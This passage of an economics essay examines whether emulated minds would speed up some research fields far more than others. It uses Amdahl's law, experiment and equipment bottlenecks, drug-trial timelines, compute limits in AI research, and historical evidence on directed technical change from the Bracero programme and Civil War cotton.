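| The same, with ideas getting harder to find | 7 months |

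Even the last figure, seven months, may be too long for a field of pure thought, because the formula counts extra speed as extra researchers. If the square root applies only to the number of researchers, seven months becomes about five hours. The formula also does not include the time AI research would spend waiting for its computers.

Hanson's reply therefore rests mainly on cost. Under the proportional pricing rule, a million mega-ems cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. At one dollar per subjective hour, the team would cost a trillion dollars per calendar hour, or about 8,800 trillion dollars a year. The world economy produces roughly 120 trillion dollars a year, so the team would cost about 73 times that amount.

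Renting the team for eight hours would cost only about 8 trillion dollars, but somebody would first have to build the hardware. The table shows how many times the economy would have to double before a given share of its output could pay to run the team continuously. The 35 percent row corresponds to all the emulation hardware in the earlier example where hardware takes half of wages.

| Share of output spent on the team | Doublings if emulations stay at one dollar an hour | Doublings if their price halves with each doubling |
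|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 percent | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 percent | 12.8 | 6.4 |

Hanson is right that much of the emulation era could pass before anyone can assemble such a team. But diminishing returns also mean that a smaller team would produce more progress per dollar. A hundred thousand kilo-ems would cost about 880 billion dollars a year, or 0.7 percent of today's world output, so an owner might be able to afford them almost immediately. They would do 100,000 times as much work as a thousand human researchers.

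Suppose this team starts work when AI is 150 years from human level at its old pace, as in Hanson's example, and then grows with an economy that doubles every month. With the same assumption about harder ideas, the formula gives the number of doublings before AI reaches human level. That number depends on how many human researchers the field had at the start, and AI now has far more than a thousand.

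| Return to parallel researchers (*a*) | Doublings, starting from 1,000 human researchers | Doublings, starting from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6.3 |

Hanson's ten doublings fall within this range, but only for a field that already has many researchers or gains little from extra ones. A small field that consists mostly of thought could advance much further, because a team that would add only modestly to AI research would multiply the small field's research labour many times over.

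## How far experiments and equipment set the pace

The research formula leaves out time spent waiting for physical processes, such as a reaction finishing or seeds growing. This waiting limits how much a field can gain from faster minds.

Suppose one research cycle, from an idea to the result of testing it, takes 100 days. Researchers spend 90 of those days thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment. Kilo-ems finish the thinking in a little over two hours, but the experiment still takes ten days, so the cycle becomes about 10 times as fast instead of 1,000. If thinking takes up a share *s* of the old cycle and becomes *k* times faster,

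speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine. With *k* = 1,000, a field that used to spend half its time thinking speeds up about 2-fold. A field that spent 90 percent of its time thinking speeds up about 10-fold, and one that spent 99 percent speeds up about 91-fold.

Extra speed soon adds little. In the 100-day example, the cycle would run 9.2 times as fast with emulations at a hundred times human speed, 9.9 times as fast with kilo-ems and 10 times as fast with mega-ems.

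The formula assumes that researchers think and wait in turn. If they already plan the next experiment while the current one runs, speeding up that planning saves no time.

### The 180-fold test

In Hanson's example, the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to a month. If all growth comes from innovation, the average field must improve 180 times as fast as before, and so must any field that keeps its relative rate. If each research cycle still produces as much progress as it used to, even instant thinking cannot speed up a field by more than 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the old cycle spent thinking. Waiting can therefore take up at most 1/180 of the old cycle, or 0.56 percent, which is two days in a one-year cycle. Kilo-ems need a little time to think, which lowers the limit to 0.46 percent.

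Very few laboratory sciences could pass this test without shortening the wait. A ten-year drug programme, for example, would have to take 20 days. The test is easier to pass if the economy grows more slowly or if part of its growth comes from added workers and machines.

| How the economy grows | Speed-up a field needs to keep its relative rate | Largest share of the old cycle that waiting can take up | Time allowed for a ten-year drug programme |
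|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles monthly, all from innovation | 180 times | 0.56 percent | 20 days |
| Doubles monthly, half from added inputs | 90 times | 1.1 percent | 41 days |
| Doubles yearly, all from innovation | 15 times | 6.7 percent | 8 months |
| Doubles yearly, half from added inputs | 7.5 times | 13 percent | 16 months |
| Growth rate only doubles, all from innovation | 2 times | 50 percent | 5 years |

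Bryan Caplan would expect no more than the last row. On Econlib, he disputes an estimate that Hanson based on 3D printers, which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replies that the real world has "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" and that if emulations did any crucial task badly, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. If such human steps made up 1 percent of the old cycle, Amdahl's law would limit the whole cycle to 100 times its old speed.

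Caplan's objection damages Hanson's growth forecast, but if it is right, slow fields would keep up more easily. If the average field only doubled its pace, a field that used to spend half of each cycle waiting for experiments and equipment could still keep up with the average. Fields with little to wait for could still pull far ahead.

The figure of 180 also depends on the average field passing the test. If every field spent a tenth of its old cycle waiting, innovation could speed up only about tenfold, and an economy that doubled every month would have to grow mainly by adding workers and machines. But all fields would speed up by the same factor, so their relative rates would not change. Waiting undermines the assumption that relative rates stay constant only if some fields spend a larger share of their time waiting than others.

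### Jones's model of research tasks

Experiments take money as well as time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the Bloom study, models research as a large set of tasks. People do some of the tasks and machines do others, where machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as it can. Its speed depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

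If *r* is the output of a task, the field's rate of progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The number θ measures the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and plenty of one task can make up for too little of another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer project with a productivity of 1 at every task. If half the tasks become infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

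Economists call this property the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

Jones takes pay to be about two thirds of research spending, and equipment and materials the rest, based on figures from the United States and the OECD. With θ = −1 and an unchanged budget, his model gives these upper limits.

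| Change | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do become free and instant | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks that machines already do become free and instant | 2.25 times |
| The same, and machines take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and machines take over nine tenths of human tasks | 225 times |

The 2.25 in the second row is the product of two equal gains. Tasks that used a third of the budget no longer delay the others, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The team can also put the money it saves into the remaining tasks, which multiplies the pace by 1.5 again.

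Emulations would reverse this case by making the human tasks nearly free while leaving the equipment unchanged. If tasks that used two thirds of the budget cost nothing, progress would become three times as fast, and spending the savings on equipment would triple it again. The average field would therefore speed up at most 9-fold on the same budget. A field that spent 95 percent of its budget on people would speed up as much as 400-fold, and one that spent 30 percent would only double its pace.

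A field could advance 180 times as fast without a larger budget only if equipment and materials made up at most 7.5 percent of its old spending. This limit is far looser than the 0.56 percent for waiting, because a team can use the wages it saves to buy more equipment.

In Jones's model, a sudden rise in spending also speeds up progress, initially in proportion, so the average field could go from a 9-fold to a 180-fold speedup by spending 20 times as much. If progress rose only with the square root of spending, the field would have to spend 400 times as much.

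Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, but to have a modest effect on drug development and particle physics. AI's 2026 results in mathematics fit the first half of this prediction.

His evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they compared research teams of different people, so the estimate applies to cheap thought and expensive machines only by analogy.

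Jones also points to research tools that have already improved almost without limit. An economist can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand. Yet he sees no sign that economics has advanced ten times as fast since statistical software arrived, though he grants that nobody knows how to measure progress in economics. Statistical software also does only part of an economist's work, while emulations could do all the thinking.

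Applying the same θ to very large changes can give absurd answers. An AI laboratory that did all its calculations on abacuses might spend half its budget on clerks to work them. With θ = −1, even free and unlimited computing would make its progress only four times as fast, so modern chips couldn't help it more than that. Yet much of modern AI research would be impossible without those chips. A vast supply of cheap thought might similarly allow kinds of research that we can't predict from today's budgets, so Jones's limits are more believable for moderate changes than for a thousandfold one.

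The model also measures progress per dollar rather than per day. In the model, a team can make up for scarce equipment by buying more, but adding a second greenhouse doesn't make plants grow faster.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Hanson's answer to the problem of waiting, in his post on Overcoming Bias, is that moderately limited fields "can spend more to compensate" and would slow only modestly. To see how much compensation they would need, suppose researchers find ways to make the waiting *q* times shorter. The formula becomes

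speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*q* + *s*/*k*)

The table gives the value of *q* that a field needs to become 180 times as fast with kilo-ems.

| Share of the old cycle spent waiting | Speed-up with no change in waiting | Reduction in waiting needed for 180-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 91 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 percent | 9.9 times | 21 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 99 times |
| 95 percent | 1.05 times | 173 times |

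A field that used to spend a hundredth of its time waiting for experiments could easily pay to shorten the wait. One that spent a tenth of its time waiting would need several improvements. For example, three methods that each cut the wait to a third would together cut it to a twenty-seventh, if their effects multiplied. A field that spent half its time waiting would need more than a modest adjustment, because its experiments would have to become almost 100 times as fast.

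The length of today's research projects, however, overstates how much physical waiting they involve, because some of the delay comes from other people's slow thinking. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays of both kinds in biomedical research. Mouse colonies take many months to breed, and some diseases appear only after the animals have aged. But a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and ethics approvals, contracts between universities and peer review add many more. If emulations ran these offices and had nothing to wait for themselves, a review that now takes 18 months could take 13 hours.

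Laboratories can also remove delays by reorganising. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from designing a drug to having experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. The company got most of its speed by building its own animal facility, getting its experiments approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that AI alone will not speed up science. It also suggests that people can often get faster experiments if they are willing to pay to keep staff and equipment ready.

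Running experiments in parallel works well when they don't depend on one another. A laboratory with enough furnaces can test a thousand alloys at once. It gets much more expensive when each result determines what to test next. If every experiment answers a yes-or-no question, the laboratory can avoid waiting by starting the follow-up experiments for both possible answers straight away. Getting through three rounds in the time of one then takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments instead of 3. Getting through ten rounds takes 1,023 instead of 10, so a tenfold speed-up takes about 100 times as many experiments. Getting through 180 rounds at once would take about 10⁵⁴ experiments, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Researchers could cut these numbers by predicting the likely answers and preparing only for those, and having many fast minds to make the predictions would help.

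Some physical processes take less time in smaller apparatus. Heat or liquid, for example, spreads through a sample a tenth as thick in about a hundredth of the time. Emulations with tiny robotic bodies might find such apparatus natural to use. But cells do not divide faster in a smaller dish, and bridge builders eventually need to know how full-sized beams age.

Simulation avoids the physical process, but the program takes time to run, and kilo-ems would wait for it as for any other experiment. Researchers must also understand the process well enough to simulate it correctly, and often they run the experiment because they do not. Similarly, missing knowledge limits the reuse of old data, since a careful analyst can find much that earlier researchers missed but cannot recover what nobody measured.

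Better-chosen experiments would help every field, though it is unclear by how much. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who disagreed. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that random noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers with more time to choose might pick a larger share of the good ones. If one experiment in ten teaches a field anything useful, better choices could multiply progress per experiment by at most ten.

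Hanson is therefore right about fields where research involves little waiting, and he would be right about many others if most of their delays were administrative. He does not estimate how many fields this covers, and the fields below differ widely.

### Scanning and modelling brains

Expansion microscopy, one of the main methods proposed for scanning a human brain, uses a gel to swell the tissue until the connections between cells are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Technicians would first cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would take four to five days to absorb the gel, swell, take up stains and pass under a microscope. Handling would take only about an hour and a half of that, so even doing it instantly would save less than 2 percent of the time.

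The blocks of brain tissue don't depend on one another, so many microscopes can scan them in parallel. About 16,000 fast microscopes could scan a whole brain in a year, and four times as many could do it in three months. The chemistry would still take several weeks, regardless of the number of microscopes.

Modelling how brain cells change with use is much harder to do in parallel. Researchers have to grow neurons, stimulate them, and then preserve them to see what changed. Preserving the cells kills them, so each sample shows the result at only one moment. Each new batch takes one to three months to mature. A million measurements would cost roughly 100 million dollars, and a laboratory with enough equipment could make them all in the same few months. But researchers would have to grow another batch to answer any new question that came out of the results.

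Today, researchers could run 60 to 180 of these batches in sequence in the time the world economy takes to double. If the economy doubled every year, they could run 4 to 12. If it doubled every month, they could finish at most one batch per doubling, and the slowest batches would take three doublings.

Researchers could simulate the molecules in a neuron instead of running a physical experiment, but with current methods each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The price of computing would have to halve 10 to 13 times, relative to the price of laboratory work, before simulation cost the same as the experiment.

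Even if thinking were free and the project had about $10 billion of equipment, it would take at least about six months, and probably more than a year, to go from neuron experiments through a mouse trial to a scan of one human brain.

In an economy of emulations, somebody would already have done enough of this work to make human emulations run. Much of neuroscience could then move to emulated brains, but researchers would still need living neurons to correct mistakes in the model or add what it left out. In work that needed living neurons, neuroscience would fall far behind the average field. Scanning more people would be easier to speed up, since owners could buy more microscopes.

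### Drug trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. An AI system identified the protein that the drug blocks, and generative AI designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, reports that its methods shorten the early laboratory stage of drug discovery to about 13 months, from an industry average of two and a half to four years. Saving that much time in a ten-year programme would make the whole process only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

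Most of the remaining time goes to testing the drug in people. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the best-known dose, 60 milligrams once a day, could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The new trial will treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose.

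Emulations could do much of the work around such a trial, such as finding patients, analysing the results and reviewing the application, in very little calendar time. But the trial's main measure is how much lung capacity a patient loses in a year. If everything except the 12 weeks and 52 weeks of treatment became instant, a ten-year programme would take about 15 months, making it 8 times as fast. That would be enough to keep the field's relative rate if the economy doubled every year and half its growth came from added inputs. If the economy doubled every month, the one-year measurement alone would take 18 times the 20 days allowed.

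Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial. Suppose the drug's benefit builds up steadily and the random error in each measurement stays the same. After one month, the benefit is a twelfth of what it would be after a year, so detecting it takes 144 times as many patients, or about 46,000 instead of 320. A one-month trial also couldn't show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears in the sixth month, which is partly why regulators ask for long trials.

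The other way to avoid slow drug trials is to simulate the patient. Someone would have to build a model of human lungs accurate enough to predict what a new molecule does to them over a year. Brain emulation would not provide one, because an emulation needs only a rough imitation of the body. An accurate model could eventually remove most of the wait for many drugs, but researchers would have to check it against real patients, so the first few years of building it would depend on the same slow trials.

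### Experiments in AI research

Forethought interviewed researchers about a scenario close to an economy of emulations. In it, 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast replaced each employee of an AI company, giving the company 900 times as much thinking. The supply of computing for experiments kept growing at its recent pace. Most researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. They were very unsure, but guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast.

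If thinking were instant, a 20-fold speed-up would mean that waiting made up 5 percent of the old cycle, and a 2-fold speed-up would mean that it made up half. Both shares are far above the strictest test's limit of 0.56 percent. But the interviews covered only five researchers. The authors found them all through their own contacts and thought they represented people who expect fast progress.

The researchers expected small experiments to gain most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. They disagreed about how many small experiments could replace a large one. Some methods work only at scale. For example, training with human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

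This would be a particular problem for fast minds, to whom computers seem slow. A kilo-em could get results as often, in subjective time, as a human researcher by shrinking every experiment a thousandfold, so that a three-month training run took about two hours on the same machine. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so an experiment a thousandth the size of today's largest would match the largest of about four and a half years ago. Kilo-ems could learn a great deal at that scale, but they would have to wait for larger runs to find out whether their findings still held at the largest scale.

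Emulated researchers would also compete with their own experiments for hardware. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company already short of computing for experiments should not use any of it to run AI researchers whose ideas are no better than those of its human staff. The argument is weaker for emulations, which might run on specialised chips that are poor at training AI, but both kinds of chip would need factories and power.

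Economists frame the disagreement as one about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. Careful researchers can get more out of each experiment, which suggests a high elasticity, but they eventually have to test their ideas, which suggests a low one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, a burst of progress driven by software alone would die out for lack of computing. But an estimate from manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research, for which Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate.

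In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave divergent results, so the data from these companies do not yet settle the question.

Economic growth can relieve a shortage of computing more easily than it can shorten a drug trial that follows lung disease for a year. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would be about five times as fast with ten times as much computing. If that relationship held over a much wider range, AI research would need about 1,700 times as much computing to become 180 times as fast. An economy that spent a constant share of its output on these experiments would reach that point after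 its output had doubled about 11 times, or 5 or 6 times if the price of computing also halved with each doubling. AI research could therefore start well behind mathematics and speed up as more chip factories were built, while drug trials would still be limited by the time it takes to see results in patients.

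## Whether cheap labour has redirected invention before

Slow experiments limit how fast a field can advance, but progress also depends on which fields people choose to work on, and prices may guide that choice. In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Expensive labour would then lead to labour-saving machines. If emulations made labour cheap, inventors would instead try to save whatever was still expensive, such as energy, land and laboratory equipment.

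But an abundant input also has more users, so the market for tools that work with it is bigger. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) puts both forces into one model. A firm pays a fixed cost to design a machine that works with one input, then holds a permanent patent and sells the machine at a monopoly price. If the input becomes more plentiful, the firm can sell more machines, which is the market-size effect. But goods made with that input also become more plentiful and cheaper, so their producers will pay less for each machine. This price effect favours inventions for the scarce input.

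### How substitution decides the direction

The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger, because it sets how much users spend on an input after its price falls. A tool that saves a tenth of an input is worth about a tenth of what users spend on that input. Suppose thought becomes 100 times cheaper relative to everything else. If the elasticity is σ, firms use 100^σ times as much thought per unit of other inputs, and their spending on thought relative to other inputs is multiplied by 100^(σ−1).

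| Elasticity | Thought used per unit of other inputs | Relative spending on thought | Inventions that gain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | A tenth | Those that save other inputs |
| 1 | 100 times | Unchanged | Neither kind |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times | Those that make thought more productive |

These are the effects before new inventions arrive. In Acemoglu's model, invention then shifts toward the input that people spend more on. If the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 2, so many inventions favour the abundant input that its relative price ends up higher than when it was scarce.

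The last section's estimates, 0.5 for research tasks and 0.7 for labour and capital in manufacturing, are both below 1. If the whole economy were like that, cheap thought would push inventors towards saving physical inputs. These inventions would still help emulations. A laboratory that runs twice as many experiments, for example, gives its researchers more to work on. *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016) explains that more of an input generally leads to technology that raises that input's relative value.

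A low elasticity would also shrink the market for emulation hardware. In the earlier example, with wages at 70 percent of world income, a 10 percent saving on hardware was worth 3.5 percent of income. If thought became 100 times cheaper and the elasticity were 0.5, wages would fall to 19 percent of income and the same saving would be worth less than 1 percent. If the elasticity were 1.5, wages would rise to 96 percent of income. Hanson's enormous market for hardware therefore depends on how well thought can replace other inputs.

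Theory doesn't settle whether scarce labour speeds up or slows down invention overall, which is harder to predict than the kind of invention it favours. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) showed that the answer depends on whether new technology raises or lowers the value of an extra worker. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) contrasts two farm inventions. A tomato harvester does the pickers' work, so it lowers the value of an extra picker, and growers want it most when pickers are scarce. A new fertiliser produces a larger crop, so it raises the value of an extra worker and sells better when labour is plentiful.

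### Mexican farm workers

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme let Mexicans take seasonal jobs on American farms, and at its height it supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise wages and employment for American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had employed few or none. They calculated that if a state lost 30 percent of its seasonal workers, wages there should have risen about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing else, or 3 percent if farmers could only buy more of their usual equipment. The data ruled out both increases, as wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers. Americans did not take more of the jobs either.

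Growers had switched to machines where they could. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) reports that machines picked 0.5 percent of California's tomatoes in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and 99.9 percent in 1970. Ohio's growers, who had hardly used Mexican workers, did not switch as quickly. No comparable machine existed for some other crops, including lettuce, asparagus and strawberries. For five of the six such crops that Clemens and colleagues tracked, the states that had lost the most workers had large and lasting falls in production compared with other states.

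The tomato harvester is an example of adoption. Scientists at the University of California, Davis, started work on it in the 1940s and also had to breed a tomato that could survive the machine. Growers could buy a harvester by 1961, after more than a decade of development. Most of them switched to it within two years of losing their workers.

San measured the effect on invention directly, using 2,563 American patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985, and assigned each patent to whichever of 16 crops its text named first. Before the programme ended, foreign workers supplied between 2 percent of seasonal labour, for tobacco, and 55 percent, for lettuce. After it ended, a crop gained about 3.3 percent more patents a year for each extra percentage point of foreign labour it had used. Patents for the half of the crops that had relied most on foreign workers rose 2.5-fold relative to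 those for the other half, or 1.8-fold when weighted by later citations.

The effect was strongest in harvesting, which took about half of the labour, and much weaker in cultivation. San found no clear effect on tools for working the soil, the task that took the least labour of the three. This pattern makes it less likely that an unrelated boom in the same crops caused the increase. Sixteen crops are a small sample, but San got similar or larger estimates by predicting each crop's use of Mexican labour from its distance to the border.

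Patents rose almost at once, peaked after three or four years and stayed high for at least 15 years. Some of the first inventions must have been nearly ready when the workers left. The long duration suggests that inventors also started new projects because of the shortage.

Invention responded to the labour shortage even though wages did not rise. San suggests that new machines kept wages down by reducing the demand for workers. A grower who could no longer find pickers also had a reason to buy a machine, whatever the average wage in the state. But the inventions did not fully make up for the lost workers, since farmland lost value in the counties that had depended most on those workers.

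Emulations would bring the opposite change, a sudden abundance of labour. San could not test whether the arrival of Mexican workers in the 1940s had slowed invention, because nobody had recorded how many worked on each crop in the early years. The effects of gaining and losing workers need not be symmetrical, since cheap workers might stop people from inventing a better harvester but would not eliminate the existing one.

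### Indian cotton in British mills

Before the American Civil War, Britain got 77 percent of its imported cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. The Union navy's blockade of Southern ports cut the American supply, and by 1862 India's share had risen to 74 percent. Indian cotton was dirtier, and its small seeds clung tightly to the fibre, so the existing machines handled it badly.

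*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) compared British patents on three kinds of machine that addressed these problems to patents on 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibre. Patents on the three rose about threefold relative to the others during the war. Their share of the total was 4 to 6 percent before the war, passed 15 percent during it and was back at 6 percent by 1867. Patents that their owners later paid to renew rose even more, so the increase was not only in trivial ideas.

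Here inventors worked on the abundant input, Indian cotton. Mills could substitute one kind of cotton for another fairly easily. An earlier study had put the elasticity of substitution at 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5 but very imprecise. In Acemoglu's model, the relative price of the abundant input recovers when the elasticity is above 2, and this seems to have happened. Indian cotton lost value relative to American cotton at the start of the war, but its relative price had recovered by 1863 and stayed at or above its old level for about a decade.

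Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but each had supplied only about 3 percent of British imports, and inventors mostly ignored them. The relative prices of both generally stayed low. This comparison is the best evidence that invention caused the recovery in the price of Indian cotton. The timing is a slight problem for this explanation, because the recovery began in October 1862, before patents on cotton gins peaked. Hanlon answers that many improvements to other machines already existed by then, and that merchants could store cotton in anticipation of better gins.

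Hanlon also considers whether mills and machine makers simply learned by working with Indian cotton. Prices would then have influenced invention by changing what people practised, without anyone calculating future profits. Emulations would learn this way too, so which explanation is right matters little for forecasting.

### Labour made of hardware

Pickers' wages can fall while the price of a harvester stays the same. Suppose a harvester costs $50,000 a year and replaces pickers who together earn $200,000 a year. If wages fell 100-fold, the pickers would cost $2,000 a year and nobody would buy the harvester.

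San applies this reasoning to AI. Early progress in AI adds to the supply of labour or lowers wages, which reduces the reward for developing it further. Cheap emulations might discourage work on conventional AI in the same way, which would prolong the era Hanson describes.

The comparison fails because emulations and conventional AI both run on hardware. A program that can do an emulation's job on a tenth of the hardware saves 90% of the cost, whether an hour of thought costs $100 or $1. The reward for inventing such a program depends on firms' total spending on emulated labour, which could grow even as the hourly wage falls. San's result therefore gives little reason to expect progress in conventional AI to slow.

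An emulation cannot do physical work such as picking tomatoes without a robotic body, so manual labour would become cheap only if robots did. Inventors would still have good reason to save manual labour. They would also have more reason to save energy if it stayed expensive relative to thought. San cites studies by Popp and by Newell and colleagues in which higher energy prices redirected invention towards energy efficiency.

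### When research gets cheaper too

Neither Mexican farm workers nor Indian cotton helped anyone do research, so the cost of inventing stayed roughly the same in both cases. Emulations could do research, which would lower that cost and change which markets were worth serving.

Suppose an invention takes 10,000 hours of thought. At 100 dollars an hour it costs a million dollars, which only a large industry can repay. At one dollar an hour it costs 10,000 dollars, which an industry a hundredth of the size can repay. At that price, inventors who ignored Brazilian cotton because the market was too small might have found it profitable. Cheap research could spread invention over more fields and make it depend less on market size.

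If half of the original million went on equipment, though, the cost would fall only to 505,000 dollars. Equipment costs could therefore hold a field back even if users badly wanted its inventions. An invention that saved physical inputs and took only thought to develop, such as a better schedule for a power station, would benefit from both cheap research and strong demand.

### Recovering the cost of an invention

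Inventors also need to keep competitors away long enough to recover their costs. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell describes growth models in which this need for a temporary monopoly limits progress, because inventions that are replaced too quickly are unprofitable. He gives the market for AI language models as a possible example, since customers soon move to whichever developer has the best one. Developers have kept investing anyway. Trammell thinks models in which progress depends mainly on the amount of research are closer to the truth, but that the alternative deserves more attention.

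This could affect some fields more than others. If an invention earns $10,000 in its first month and its profits then grow as fast as invested money, each month of monopoly adds $10,000 to its present value, so a five-year monopoly is worth $600,000.

| Cost of the invention | Monopoly needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of thought at 100 dollars | 50 months |
| 5,000 hours of thought at one dollar | Half a month |
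| The same cheap thought and 50,000 dollars of equipment | 5.5 months |

When thought is cheap, inventors need a much shorter lead over imitators, but only where thought is most of the cost. The products at the greatest disadvantage are those that take expensive tests to develop and that anyone can copy from a finished sample. But slow experiments can also protect an inventor. If a competing drug needs its own one-year trial, the first drug may have the market to itself for a year. The need for a monopoly would therefore move effort away from products that are expensive to develop and easy to copy, but it wouldn't necessarily favour fast fields over slow ones.

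Patents could lengthen the lead if the patent office worked fast enough. Patents in San's sample took an average of 2.6 years from application to publication, during which an economy that doubles every month would double 31 times. Kilo-em examiners could do the same work in about 23 hours. A 20-year patent would outlast Hanson's era, so the first inventor in a field might then be able to block all later inventors.

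Private rewards can also draw researchers into competition that adds little. Trammell mentions recent work by James Bessen and a coauthor, who argue that new research increasingly takes business from earlier research. A firm can earn billions by being slightly ahead of a competitor that would have served customers almost as well. Trammell isn't sure they are right. If they are, owners of cheap researchers might assign many of them to this kind of competition, and a field could receive far more research without advancing much faster.

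### How large the change could be

The historical increases of about 2.5-fold and threefold were in the number of patents, and technology did not necessarily improve by the same factors. Hanlon estimates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell from 22 percent to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent by 1866–68. Each pound of cotton therefore yielded only 5 to 8 percent more yarn, although better machines may also have saved labour and time.

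We also can't simply scale up the results. In San's data, removing about 16 percent of a crop's workers was associated with 71 percent more patents, as if patents were inversely proportional to the cube of the labour supply. By that rule, a thousandfold increase in labour would cut such patents to a billionth of their old number, which is absurd.

Acemoglu's reasoning gives a more plausible figure. If thought became 100 times cheaper, the value of saving physical inputs relative to saving thought would rise about 4-fold with an elasticity of 0.7, and 10-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. If research labour shifts in proportion to these rewards, and progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.5 or 0.75, then progress in technologies that save physical inputs would speed up by a factor of 2 to 6 relative to progress in those that save thought. With an elasticity of 1 there would be no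 relative change, and with a higher one technologies that save physical inputs would fall behind.

This range is close to the historical changes, and its lower end matches the factor of two that Hanson treats as minor. It also applies best to narrow technologies. Gins advanced faster than other textile machines, and lettuce harvesters faster than tobacco harvesters, but neither study shows a whole science advancing faster than another because an input became cheap.

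The speed of the response is harder to apply to an em economy. Gin patents took two or three years to peak, and a kilo-em lives through three years in about 26 hours, so ems could design machines to suit new prices within days. Building and testing the machines would take longer, and by then prices might have changed again. British inventors had reason to expect a lasting change in supply, because many people doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. If prices changed every few weeks, inventors would have to predict what prices would be when they finished their work, and some would economise on the wrong input.

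## Whether slow fields hold back fast ones

A field that fast minds could push far ahead may still depend on slower fields. It may use their ideas, buy their tools and materials, or make one part of a product that also needs parts from them. If fields depend on each other strongly enough, their relative rates of progress cannot change much, even if they differ greatly in how much thinking, waiting and money they need.

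### Ideas that spread between fields

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that innovations in different areas help each other. AlphaFold's protein structures, for example, came to biology from machine learning. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a technology for developing new technologies, but warn that experiments and clinical trials may limit the overall gain for a long time.

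A small calculation shows how much such spillovers could matter. Suppose two fields now advance equally fast. Without spillovers, emulations would speed up a field of pure thought 1,000-fold and a laboratory field 10-fold. Now suppose each field gets a fifth of its progress from the other's ideas, and that this part speeds up as much as the other field does. Then

speed-up of the thinking field = 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × speed-up of the laboratory field

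speed-up of the laboratory field = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × speed-up of the thinking field

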